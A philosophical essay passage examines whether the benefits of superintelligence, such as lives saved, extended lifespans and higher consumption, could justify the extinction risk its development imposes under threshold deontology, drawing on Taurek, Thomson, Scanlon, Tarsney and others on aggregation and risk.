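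So preventing deaths from disease and ageing is the kind of benefit that can count towards a threshold. Whether preventing a million such deaths counts for more than preventing one is a separate question.

### Whether deaths add up

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a supply of a life-saving drug. One patient needs all of it, and five others need a fifth each. Taurek disagrees with most people, who think it obvious that the five should get the drug. If the drug belonged to the one patient, David, and someone urged him to give it up because five deaths would be worse than one, Taurek thinks David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" David's death would be worse for David, and each of the other deaths would be worse for the person who died, but no one would suffer five deaths. Taurek says the same of pain, since many people's minor headaches do not "add up to anyone's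 experiencing a migraine."

Taurek infers that if David may keep his drug, a friend who owned the drug could also give it to him and let the five strangers die. Taurek is discussing whom to save, but if five deaths do not outweigh one even then, they can hardly justify killing somebody. He says that if the five attacked David and took his drug, they would be murderers. For someone who shares this view, a day's 170,000 deaths are separate losses, with no total to compare with a threshold.

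Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines a similar argument of Taurek's about choosing between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Taurek assumes that the second stranger may save his own arm, and that the rest of us ought to do the same as he ought to do. It would follow that we needn't save the life either. Parfit asks whether some difference between him and us could block this conclusion, and an obvious one is that the arm is his. People may give their own lives and limbs extra weight, but a bystander has no such reason to favour a stranger's arm over another stranger's life. Similarly, David's right to keep his drug doesn't show that an impartial rescuer should be indifferent between one death and five.

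Adding up every benefit, however small, would be just as extreme. In T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a technician called Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting very painful electric shocks. His rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. If they wait until the match ends, his injuries will get no worse, but he will be in agony for another hour. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, however many people are watching. If small disappointments could add up without limit, the rescuers ought to wait if enough people were watching.

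Limited aggregation is meant to accommodate both this judgement and the judgement that five deaths are worse than one. On this view, many smaller claims can outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. For example, Tomlin notes that many people would save a large enough group from paralysis rather than one person from death, but would not let one person die to prevent mild headaches, however many there were. F. M. Kamm defends a version called the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities. If we can save only one of two people from death, and saving one of them would also cure a third person's sore throat, Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide whom we save.

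Supporters of limited aggregation have to say which claims are relevant. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar builds on Voorhoeve's answer, which depends on what people have to sacrifice for one another. You would have a duty to put up with a headache if that were the only way to save a stranger's life, so your claim to avoid the headache can't compete with the stranger's claim to be saved. But you would not have to give up your legs, so a claim to keep one's legs is relevant, and enough such claims could outweigh one life. Voorhoeve's formulation in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017) is that we should count someone's claim only if we could sympathise with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim.

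These principles are about whom to help. Tomlin points out that someone could let enough headaches outweigh a life when choosing whom to save, and still forbid killing anyone to cure headaches. However, a benefit too slight to compete with a person's claim to be saved is surely also too slight to compete with the stricter claim not to be killed. So a benefit must at least pass the test set by limited aggregation before it can count towards a threshold for killing.

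### Objections to limited aggregation

Alastair Norcross argues that enough headaches can outweigh a life. In one of his arguments, preventing some large number of slightly lesser harms seems more important than preventing one death, preventing a still larger number of slightly smaller harms seems more important than that, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who disagrees must reject one of the steps or deny that the steps combine. Supporters of limited aggregation can deny that they combine, because they are mostly discussing whom we should save, not which outcome is worse. Tomlin, although a critic of limited aggregation, accepts that what we ought to choose can depend on which other people need help.

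Norcross also argues that we already trade lives for convenience. Governments could save lives by lowering speed limits, but few people want them lowered very far. Lazar adds the example of driving to the shop for popcorn and chocolate. If enough people make such trips, a driver will eventually kill someone. Lazar replies that trivial benefits may outweigh a very small risk of death to each person, even when somebody will almost certainly die, but may not outweigh a high risk to one person. This view allows driving without allowing Jones's rescuers to wait. It helps AI developers much less, because a 10% chance of extinction is a high risk for each person it endangers.

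Tomlin's objections concern groups whose members have claims of different strengths. Suppose that saving ten people from severe impairment matters more than saving one from death, and that saving ten from mild impairment matters more than saving one from severe impairment, but that mild impairments are not relevant to death. A lifeboat crew can reach either a hundred people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment, but not both groups. The crew heads for the hundred, then learns that someone in that group is also dying.

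A dying person among the hundred should give the crew more reason to keep rowing towards them. But if every claim has to be relevant to the strongest claim in either group, the hundred mild impairments no longer count. That leaves one death against ten severe impairments, so the adviser has to tell the crew to turn round and abandon the hundred because a dying person is with them.

The adviser could avoid this by comparing each claim only with the claims of the other group. But suppose ten severe impairments just outweigh one death, and we then add one mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion to the other. The first counts, because it competes with nothing worse than a severe impairment. The billion don't count, because they compete with a death. One mild impairment could therefore lead the adviser to favour the dying person's side over ten severe impairments and a billion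 mild ones.

Joe Horton has turned difficulties like these into a general dilemma. As Hart (2024) explains in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, some versions of limited aggregation let a losing group win after it has gained fewer and weaker claims than its rival. Others imply that merging two winning groups, and merging the two groups they defeated, can reverse the result. On Tomlin's assumptions, 200 mild impairments outweigh 15 severe ones, and one death outweighs one severe impairment. After merging, one side has one death and 200 mild impairments, and the other has 16 severe impairments. If the death makes the mild impairments irrelevant, the 16 severe impairments win.

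Hart denies that the dilemma is fatal, or even genuine. Lazar offers a partial reply to a simpler version of Tomlin's objection, in which we can either save one person's life or save another person from quadriplegia and many others from headaches. The people with headaches would have a duty to bear them to save a life. But here their sacrifice would achieve only the difference between one person's death and another's quadriplegia. Lazar thinks they need not make it for so little, so their headaches count after all.

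This explains why small claims sometimes matter beside large ones, but it doesn't give a rule for every mixed group. One could instead ignore all claims below a fixed level of seriousness, whatever the competing claims are. The lifeboat crew would then never have to turn round, but mild impairments would either fall below the level and never count against severe ones, or fall above it and, in large enough numbers, outweigh a death.

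The objections show that nobody has an easy formula for limited aggregation, but they don't make it plausible that Jones should suffer for the sake of a football match. The benefits of AI would range from cures for dying children to cheaper films, but the dispute over which benefits count may affect the override argument less than it seems. If superintelligence saved billions of lives, those lives would make up nearly all of the benefit, even if cheaper films counted too.

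### A threshold that doesn't add benefits together

Thomson applies these questions directly to constraints. Under her Tradeoff Idea, we may infringe a person's claim if and only if doing so would be "sufficiently much better" for the people it benefits than respecting the claim would be for the person who holds it. An earlier version compared the gains with the losses of everyone who would lose. Thomson changed it because it gave no special place to the person whose claim is at issue.

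What counts as "sufficiently much better" depends on how strict the claim is, which Thomson measures by how bad infringing it would be for the person who holds it. Saving a net four lives is enough to justify kicking someone in the shin, which causes brief pain and a bruise, but not cutting up the surgeon's healthy patient. If the person kicked had a rare disease that made any kick fatal, his claim not to be kicked would be as strict as his claim not to be killed. Thomson treats this sliding-scale threshold as a simplification. For example, it leaves out the necessity condition. Thomson counts getting the person's permission as an alternative to infringing the claim, so developers could not rely on the Tradeoff Idea while refusing to ask people who might agree.

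Thomson then considers whether we may kick someone to give tiny satisfactions to a very large number of people. She thinks we may not, and proposes the High-Threshold Thesis to explain why: we may infringe a claim only if at least one person's gain would justify the infringement by itself. In her words, "where claims are concerned, the numbers do not count."

Under the High-Threshold Thesis, we may cause someone pain to save a life, because one life is enough to justify that. But one life is not enough to justify killing someone, so we may not kill one person even to save a billion. Thomson thinks the same is true of blinding people or cutting off their legs. She calls claims against such harms maximally stringent, because no amount of good could justify infringing them. Despite its name, then, the thesis is absolutist about killing, and Janik would have to let the bomb go off.

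Thomson knows that readers become nervous when the number of lives reaches the population of Asia. She suspects they feel that the victim ought to volunteer. She grants that they may be right, but replies that nobody may take blood by force even from people who ought to give it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a duty to volunteer settles the matter, but it doesn't answer Johnson's argument that Janik owes respect to the people he could save as well as to the bystander. The thesis also contradicts the widely shared judgement that someone may kill one person if nothing else will save eight billion. Thomson doesn't insist on the thesis, but says that those who reject it must find another explanation of why nobody may kill a person to cure billions of minor headaches.

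The thesis is less strict about risk than it first appears. Thomson is inclined to let a good chance of a benefit justify an infringement even if the benefit never arrives. She measures this "advantage" by multiplying the size of the benefit by the increase in its probability. Suppose you and Bloggs would each lose as much as the other by dying. Exposing you to a 1% risk of death to raise Bloggs's chance of survival by 99 percentage points would then give Bloggs an advantage 99 times as great as the one you would lose. That might be enough to justify the infringement, although Thomson doesn't specify how many times greater the advantage must be. So deaths from disease could still help to justify risky AI development, provided that one patient's improved prospects would justify the risk to another person.

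Developers would have to repeat that comparison to justify the risk to each of the billions of people who bear it, including those with the most to lose. Similarly, in one of Thomson's cases, kicking a man would save five lives but also knock a bystander off a cliff. The bystander's claim makes the kick wrong, however weak the kicked man's claim is.

### Centuries added to one life

Superintelligence could let each person live for many centuries. In his simplest model, Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, because their risk of death would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. Each person would gain about 1,360 years on average, and this benefit is large without adding different people's gains together. Taurek's question, "Worse for whom?", therefore has an answer, because missing the benefit would be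 worse for each person who would have received it.

But even an enormous gain to one person may not justify harming someone else. Thomson thinks it is clear that no benefit to one other person, however large, could justify killing you. Nozick raised a related problem with his "utility monster", a creature that gets so much happiness from each sacrifice that maximising happiness would require sacrificing everyone to it. A person who could gain a thousand years of life from your death would be a milder version of this monster. You would have even more reason to complain about being killed for them than about being killed to save someone from dying young, because you would lose your only chance of a normal life so that someone else could live many times as long.

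The verdict can also depend on whether a threshold counts lives or years. Suppose that killing one person with 40 years left would give thirty others 1,360 extra years each. If the threshold counts lives, a multiplier of 1,000 forbids the killing. If it counts years, the same multiplier requires a gain of more than 40,000 years, and the thirty would gain 40,800, so the killing would be permissible. Most threshold deontologists would surely reject that result. When they say that a thousand lives might justify a killing, they mean a thousand people who would otherwise die, not thirty people who would live for a very long time. Someone who counts years would therefore probably need a much higher multiplier.

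The gain also shrinks if later years are worth less than earlier ones, which Bostrom allows for in some of his models. At the rate of diminishing value he takes from health economics, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. For someone who cared 3% less about each successive year, 1,400 years would be worth less than one and a half times as much as 40, even without any other reduction.

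The "full cup" view goes further, holding that it is a misfortune to die before about seventy, but that people who live much longer are not significantly better off, because they have already had a full life. Bostrom distinguishes this from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, on which people who die early miss their fair share of years. If everyone began to live to 500, a fair share would presumably become longer, but on the full cup view a full life would still be about seventy years.

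If the full cup view is right, superintelligence would still greatly benefit children with fatal diseases and adults who would otherwise die at fifty, and it could make everyone's life better while it lasted. But most of the added centuries would count for little. Young people would have the most to lose from a failed launch, since it could end their lives before their cups were full, while old people would have little to gain or lose. Bostrom concludes that the best launch date would then be significantly later.

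Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. Superintelligence might restore people's health and keep their friends alive, and he sees no reason why another good year should then stop being valuable just because someone has already had seventy. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live, and a year later the survivors were even less willing to give up time.

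This is good evidence against putting the limit at seventy. People who are old and ill enough to be in hospital value their remaining time highly, so healthy people of the same age probably do too. It is much weaker evidence about whether someone's ninth century would be as valuable as their first, which nobody can know now. Still, it seems to be up to defenders of the full cup to explain why a happy, healthy person would lose little by dying.

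But even if Bostrom is right about this and the added centuries would be very good for the people who got them, it doesn't follow that missing them is the kind of catastrophe that lifts a constraint. A threshold deontologist could count the death of a 30-year-old fully towards the threshold, give some weight to the death of an 85-year-old, and hold that nobody may kill to give people a ninth century of life, however wonderful it would be. The added centuries are a better reason to risk one's own life, as in Bostrom's surgery comparison, than to impose that risk on others.

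### Higher consumption for billions

Superintelligence might also make billions of people richer. The total gain could be huge even if each person's share was modest, so the objection to adding up benefits across people matters most here. Thomson's example of tiny satisfactions for many people and Scanlon's example of football fans apply directly to cheaper entertainment and faster deliveries.

Whether a benefit counts depends on how much each person would gain and how badly off they would otherwise be. For someone who can't afford clean water or malaria treatment, a higher income may be the difference between life and death, and it should count in the same way as a cure. For a well-paid lawyer, a 10% pay rise is trivial compared with a life. Voorhoeve's approach helps with cases in the middle. The lawyer would have a duty to give up the pay rise if that were the only way to save a stranger's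 life, so the pay rise isn't relevant to a claim against being killed. A family might not have a duty to give up its only chance of escaping poverty, so that chance could count. Bostrom's models include the possibility that life after superintelligence would be twice as good as it is now, and an improvement that large could count for almost anyone.

Developers therefore can't settle whether AI's benefits count towards a threshold by quoting a forecast of world output. A trillion dollars could count for a great deal if it lifted the poorest people out of danger, but it might not count at all if it were spread thinly among people who are already comfortable.

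### People not yet born

Finally, superintelligence might allow vast numbers of future people to live good lives. On an impersonal view, which counts all possible future generations, this could be the largest benefit. Bostrom's calculation leaves it out because it uses a person-affecting view, limited to people who already exist.

Taurek's question is hardest to answer for people who might never exist. If developers never build superintelligence and a happy person therefore never exists, this is worse for nobody. Thomson's Tradeoff Idea compares what is good for particular people, and on Voorhoeve's principle, only individuals with something at stake have claims. A merely possible person does not seem to have anything at stake. This fits what most people think about constraints. Few would let a surgeon kill a patient because the death would somehow lead to the birth of a thousand happy children.

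A person-affecting view can still count the benefits of superintelligence, such as new cures, to future people who will exist whatever we do. But there may not be many of them. Whether anyone builds superintelligence would affect where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations almost nobody would exist both in a future with superintelligence and in one without it. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Someone born in 2150 in a world with superintelligence could be glad of it, but would probably never have been born without it.

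The override argument might fail even if person-affecting views are wrong and creating happy people is a great good, because extinction would prevent all those lives too, and a slower, safer route could still lead to most of them. The section "Preventing extinction as a reason to break other constraints" discusses how much those lives add to the badness of extinction.

### Which views count which benefits

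The table shows how each view applies to the four kinds of benefit. Most entries are inferences, since few of these philosophers were writing about AI.

| View | Lives saved from disease | Centuries added to one life | Higher consumption for billions | Good lives for people not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding all benefits, including those to possible people | Yes | Yes | Yes, even tiny gains | Yes |
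| Adding all benefits to existing people, as in Bostrom's models | Yes | Yes | Yes, even tiny gains | No |
| Taurek: numbers don't count | Each life matters, but there is no total | Yes, as one person's gain | Each gain matters, but there is no total | No |
| Limited aggregation (Scanlon, Kamm, Voorhoeve) | Yes, and they add up | Yes, if losing them is serious enough | Only gains that are serious for each person | No, unless possible people have claims |
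| Thomson's High-Threshold Thesis | Only one person's rescue at a time, which could justify pain or perhaps a risk but never killing | As for lives saved | Only if one person's gain is large enough by itself | No |
| "Full cup" view | Mainly deaths before about seventy | Very little | Yes, if it makes life better | Takes no position |

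## How probabilities enter the threshold test

Janik knew that killing the bystander would save 10,001 people, but nobody knows whether superintelligence would cure everyone, kill everyone or do something in between. A threshold such as "killing one person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000" doesn't cover cases where the rescue might fail. Threshold deontologists need another rule for taking probabilities into account, and the same act can be permissible under one such rule and forbidden under another.

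### Two tests that disagree

Suppose that killing one person is permissible if it saves at least 1,000 others. One way to extend this rule to uncertain cases, the expected-lives test, is to multiply the number of lives by the chance of saving them and compare the result with 1,000. Another, the likelihood test, is to require that the act have at least, say, a 50% chance of saving 1,000 or more people.

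| What killing one person would achieve | Expected lives saved | Expected-lives test | Chance of saving at least 1,000 | Likelihood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance of saving 1,500 | 750 | Fails | 50% | Passes |
| A 10% chance of saving 20,000 | 2,000 | Passes | 10% | Fails |

Lazar's *In dubious battle* discusses a similar choice for deontologists who write about killing. They could adopt a standard like the criminal courts' proof beyond a reasonable doubt, or they could fit their theory into decision theory. Lazar thinks the courtroom standard faces insurmountable objections.

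An obvious objection to the likelihood test is that it allows a killing with a 50% chance of saving exactly 1,000 people but forbids one with a 49% chance of saving all eight billion. The test also seems to use the wrong criterion, because the right choice under uncertainty needn't be one that will probably look right in hindsight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Frank Jackson's case of Jill, a doctor who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe A, even though she is certain that she would prescribe something else if she knew all the facts.

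The expected-lives test handles Jill's case well, because a small improvement on drug A isn't worth a 50% chance of death. But it also has the awkward result that someone could kill for a one-in-eight-million chance of saving eight billion people, because that chance equals 1,000 expected lives. The victim would certainly die, and the killing would almost certainly save no one.

A cautious deontologist could require an act to pass both tests. Nagel's description of a case as both "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain" suggests something like this. Neither act in the table would then be permissible. The combined rule still has a sudden jump at 50%, but it fits the idea that a constraint protects people from agents who are merely hopeful.

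Decision theory also threatens to turn permissions into duties. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the best expected result, so refusing to kill would be wrong whenever killing had the best expected result. Many deontologists believe instead in lesser-evil options, where someone may do the lesser evil but may also decline to. A bystander may divert the trolley from five people to one, or may leave it alone. It seems likely that this is because a duty to harm someone takes more justification than a permission does, since a duty puts the victim even further at other people's disposal. This seems a better explanation than that the two choices are about equally good, because the bystander still seems free to refuse if there are twenty people on the track, when diverting the trolley would save fifteen more lives. A rule for uncertain cases can allow for this by letting people turn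 down the option with the best expected result when it would impose an unreasonable burden on someone else. Even if the expected benefits of superintelligence reached the threshold, then, an engineer who refused to help build it would be doing nothing wrong.

### The two skiers

The likelihood test has a further problem when someone takes several risks. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed this in 2006 with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. You believe you may kill people who deliberately attack others but must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. You don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

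Suppose you may shoot if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%, and each of two skiers has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either one alone. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so you may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately would allow you to kill both with two bullets, but not with a single bullet that hit them both, because that one shot would carry the whole 15% risk. It would be strange if the number of bullets determined whether you may kill them.

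Jackson and Smith were criticising absolutists, but a threshold deontologist who uses the likelihood test has the same problem. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives for one killing and 2,000 for two, and each of two killings has an independent 60% chance of saving 1,500 people. Each killing passes the test alone, but the pair fails because it meets its threshold only if both rescues succeed, and the chance of that is 36%. The expected-lives test is more consistent here. Each killing saves 900 lives in expectation and the pair saves 1,800, so they fail both separately and together.

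That consistency depends on using a multiplier. If the threshold instead added 999 to the number of deaths, someone could make two wrong acts permissible by doing both. Each killing would still fail by itself, but the two together would pass because they would need to save only 1,001 people.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch developed the person-by-person test that Tenenbaum criticised as a reply to Jackson and Smith. If the limit on risk applies to each person separately, you may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because each has only an 8% chance of being an innocent victim. The proposal has some appeal because rights belong to individuals.

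Huemer objects with a case in which a soldier can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building where there is a 10% chance that all 500 people inside are innocent. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk of wrongful death, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%. A limit on each person's risk is therefore not enough to determine which acts are permissible.

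The proposal also fails when the same person bears several risks. If A and B each expose you to an 8% chance of wrongful death, each risk is below the limit but the combined risk is above it, just as with the skiers. Huemer admits such cases are rarer in ordinary life, but they are normal for AI, because every release of a system that might cause extinction endangers the same eight billion people.

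### Whether constraints need an exact weight

Absolutists need some limit on risk to keep their prohibitions from being either absurdly demanding or irrelevant. Huemer thinks such a limit doesn't save their view, because absolutists who adopt one must deny that two acts are right together whenever each is right regardless of whether the agent does the other.

They could reply that a person's earlier risks use up some of an overall allowance. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Even if each convicted person had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being innocent, a million convictions would punish about a hundred innocent people. An overall allowance would therefore require any large country to close its courts. If each juror had a personal allowance instead, one jury might convict on a 95% probability of guilt while another needed 99%, because the second jury's members had already risked convicting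 an innocent person in an earlier trial.

Huemer recommends giving up absolutism and multiplying the weight of a constraint by the probability of breaking it, as in the multiplicative model that Tenenbaum rejects. Threshold deontologists can do this because they already accept that enough good can outweigh a constraint. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, objects that this approach abandons most of what made deontology distinctive. That seems overstated for the threshold view, since a surgeon who needs 1,000 expected lives saved to justify one expected killing is still very different from a consequentialist. Tenenbaum's doubts about the model are more serious, but a deontologist can share them and still use multiplication as a rough guide.

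### A limit derived from dominance

Tarsney uses a principle called stochastic dominance to look for a limit on risk that isn't arbitrary and doesn't require weighing. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. The heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads, but it is no more likely to reach any given sum. It is hard to see why anyone would choose a dominated option.

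In Tarsney's main example, a man has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. He would enjoy the game more, so without a promise the game scores 20 and painting scores 5. Keeping a promise is infinitely good, and breaking one is infinitely bad. If there is a 50% chance that he promised, both options have a 50% chance of scoring at least 20. But painting is certain to score at least 5, and only painting could score infinitely well, so painting dominates. If the chance is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of scoring at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance, so neither option dominates. The 50% limit follows from the structure of the choice, so nobody has to pick it. The argument works just as well with very large finite values in place of infinite ones, so threshold deontologists can use it too.

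The result is weaker than it looks. Tarsney agrees that a judge should care about a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and he offers 50% only as a limit that any stricter principle must respect. A limit that high would also allow nearly any AI project. The example also treats keeping a promise as enormously good, whereas declining to kill someone seems merely not wrong. If declining scores zero, it never dominates a risky act with some chance of scoring more. Tarsney can drop the assumption that compliance is enormously good when the agent is also uncertain enough about other sources of value. The limit may then fall close to zero, but it depends on how uncertain the agent is, which is hardly easier to establish than a threshold.

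In the skiers case, Tarsney answers that the marksman faces two choices, one about each skier, even if he carries out both with one bullet. He may therefore shoot both. But if the only available shot would hit both skiers, he faces just one choice, and the shot is forbidden. Tarsney accepts that it is very counterintuitive for the verdict to depend on whether the marksman could have shot them separately.

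### Ranking duties first and ignoring small risks

Other philosophers have tried to make strict priorities workable. Their efforts matter even to people who reject absolutism about killing, because anyone who thinks no number of headaches could outweigh a life accepts a strict priority of the same kind. Giving death an infinite negative value doesn't work, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor choosing between three medicines that carry a 20% risk, a 1% risk and a minute risk of a fatal reaction. If death had infinite negative value, all three would come out equally bad.

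In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) defends these theories using decision theory. As Smith explains the proposal, each option gets two expected scores, one for deaths and one for headaches. The agent compares the scores for deaths first and considers headaches only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. Under this rule, called lexicographic expected value, the doctor should choose the safest medicine, which is the correct result. But by itself, the rule would also forbid driving to the pharmacy to relieve any number of headaches, because the drive might kill someone. Lee-Stronach therefore leaves out possibilities below a minimum probability, which can vary with the moral stakes and with how much time the agent has.

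In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) raises four objections to ignoring small probabilities. The first is that the verdict depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Boris and Doris are military commanders who each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and they may ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 civilians, so he may not fire. Doris's would hit either a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. Each of those possibilities has a probability of 0.2%, so she ignores both and fires. An AI developer could likewise ignore ten separate ways for a system to kill everyone, each with a 0.2% chance, even though together they add up to a risk of about 2%.

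Someone who ignores small risks has no reason to prefer one of them to another. Barrington imagines a clinician who may disregard risks below one in 500,000, and who therefore has no reason to prefer a vaccine with a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient to one that is a hundred times deadlier. Ignoring a small risk also means ignoring how bad the outcome would be. Suppose your chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way to work is small enough to ignore. If your car contained a device that would set off all the world's nuclear warheads when it hit someone, you should stay at home, but a rule that ignores the possibility of hitting anyone would treat that car like an ordinary one.

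Barrington's last objection is that ignoring a possibility distorts other decisions. Suppose a man who wants to play the trumpet ignores the one-in-365 chance that his housemate is at home. A rich friend then offers him a bet that pays $1 billion if the housemate is there and loses him a penny if he isn't. Because the man is ignoring the possibility that he would win, he has to refuse the bet, even though it is excellent.

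Strict priority is also too rigid when every option carries a risk too large to ignore. *Absolutist AI* points out that the agent must then take whichever option has the smallest risk of breaking a duty, regardless of the benefits lost. A government choosing between a 3% and a 2.9% chance of extinction would have to choose 2.9%, even if this meant giving up every cure that AI could provide.

Barrington's alternative is to rule out acts instead of ignoring possibilities. The agent first discards every option whose risk of breaking a duty is too serious, then chooses the remaining option with the best expected value. The nuclear car and the deadlier vaccine are no longer a problem, because all their possible results count at the second stage. Of these proposals, this one suits AI best, because it lets a developer weigh small dangers against benefits while setting a limit that no benefit can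 override. It still needs a rule for how risks combine.

### Adding up the risks of AI releases

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of AI-caused extinction that a person would accept in return for AI's benefits their "Faust parameter". Suppose yours is 2%, and a company wants to release a system that carries exactly that risk. You might agree. But if the company releases a series of systems, each with an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ after n releases. That is about 10% after five releases and 18% after ten, and it passes 50% at the 35th.

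Few people who accepted a 2% risk would accept 50%, so the 2% figure makes sense only as a limit on a whole programme. A total of 2% spread equally over 35 releases allows each one a risk of about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,700. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes such thresholds as limits on acceptable estimated risk, defined by the likelihood and severity of harm. A regulator would also have to say which releases, or what period, the limit covers when releases are repeated.

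This is the overall allowance that seemed absurd for jurors. In a related objection, Tarsney supposes that it is permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. If a thousand people each do this once, in different places, at least one innocent person will almost certainly die, but each of them seems to have acted permissibly. Tarsney finds it implausible that one person would be forbidden to do the same thing a thousand times merely because she had used up her lifetime "moral risk budget".

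The objection is much weaker for extinction. In Tarsney's example, each risky act endangers a different person and saves a different group of ten. With AI, the same people face every risk, and they can't receive the same benefit every time. If one release cured ageing, that would be a reason to accept some danger from it, but not a reason to accept danger from the next release. People who have already borne a large risk can reasonably refuse another.

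But it is unclear whose budget this is. If five companies each had an allowance of 2%, the total risk would be nearly 10%. If they shared one allowance, a reckless company could use all of it and leave nothing for a careful one. A public authority could divide the allowance in advance, as governments do with pollution permits. Without such an authority, a company that considers only its own releases will understate the danger it is helping to create.

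The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent, which they may not be. If all 35 systems relied on the same safety method, and that method had a 2% chance of being fatally flawed, the total risk could be as low as 2%. Several safe releases could also make people more confident in the method. But later systems would be more capable, and a method that controls a weak system might not control a strong one. The 50% figure therefore illustrates how a limit on the risk of each release can allow a much larger total risk, and is not a forecast.

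### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

The expected-lives test allowed someone to kill for a one-in-eight-million chance of saving everyone. Philosophers call this sort of reasoning fanaticism. By the encyclopedia's definition, fanaticism implies that any certain good, however great, is worth less than a tiny chance of some sufficiently enormous good. It also implies that a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome can outweigh any certain good. Barrington recounts Bostrom's story of a mugger who has no weapon but promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return for his wallet. If Pascal thinks the promise is too unlikely to be worth his wallet, but gives it any probability at all, the mugger can always promise more.

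Both sides of the argument about AI can reason like this. If a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a million billion good future lives, its expected benefit is a million lives, enough to pass a threshold of 1,000. But an opponent can reply that the project also has a tiny chance of causing an extinction that would prevent just as many lives. The decision then depends on which of the two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody has evidence about that. Counting only people who are already alive reduces the problem, since only eight billion lives are then at stake, but doesn't eliminate it, as the one-in-eight-million case shows.

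There are respectable arguments for fanaticism, including one in the encyclopedia that is based on Kowalczyk's work. Suppose you can either give a benefit to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Everyone has the same chance of benefiting either way, but the gamble offers a larger benefit, so it is better for each of them. Yet the gamble will almost certainly help nobody, and the argument works for any number of people.

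One argument against maximising expected value uses a game that pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The expected payment is infinite, so someone who maximises expected money must value a ticket more than any prize it could win. An upper limit on value would avoid this, but such a limit is hard to accept when the value consists of people's lives. Saving one more person surely doesn't matter less because others are already safe. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes relying on stochastic dominance instead, which under enough background uncertainty supports most ordinary expected-value reasoning without all of its paradoxes.

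Deontologists don't have to settle this dispute. The argument about the million people concerns how to hand out a benefit when nobody will be harmed, so someone could accept it and still say that a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit never justifies killing. If a benefit had to reach a minimum probability before it could override a constraint, developers couldn't justify a serious danger by a remote chance of paradise, and their opponents couldn't justify an assassination by a remote chance of saving the world. The minimum would be somewhat arbitrary, like every other threshold. It would also need to apply to a benefit as a whole, so that nobody could get around it by dividing the benefit into improbable parts or lumping unrelated benefits together.

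A tiny risk of extinction should instead count in proportion to its probability and severity. Someone who put the risk at one in a billion could fairly compare AI to driving, but Barrington's nuclear car is a good reason not to ignore such a risk altogether. A developer who could easily remove it ought to do so.

### When there is no reliable probability

So far the numbers have been given, but for superintelligence there are no past cases from which to calculate them, and well-informed people disagree by large factors. The encyclopedia distinguishes what someone ought to do given their beliefs from what they ought to do given their evidence. A developer's evidence seems to be a better standard than its own best guess, because a company shouldn't be able to make a dangerous project permissible by hiring optimists.

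The evidence may not support any single probability, so philosophers sometimes use a range. Suppose, for illustration, that any estimate from 0.1% to 20% is reasonable for the chance that a project will cause extinction, and that the highest risk anyone may impose is 2%. On one view, there is no fact about whether the project is permissible. On a more permissive view, developers may go ahead because at least one reasonable estimate is below the limit. The encyclopedia notes a worry that this view would permit almost anything when the consequences are uncertain enough. More cautious views give extra weight to the higher estimates.

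For a threshold deontologist, the constraint itself should help decide between these views. If people are entitled not to be endangered unless enough is at stake, whoever endangers them must show that the exception applies. A surgeon can't cut up a patient just because one reasonable estimate puts the number of lives saved above 1,000. By the same reasoning, developers would need to show that their project meets the threshold on every reasonable estimate, or nearly every one. People who want to break a constraint to stop AI would have to meet the same standard. The standard is demanding but not impossible to meet. A project that passed even on the most pessimistic reasonable estimate would meet it, even though experts disagree.

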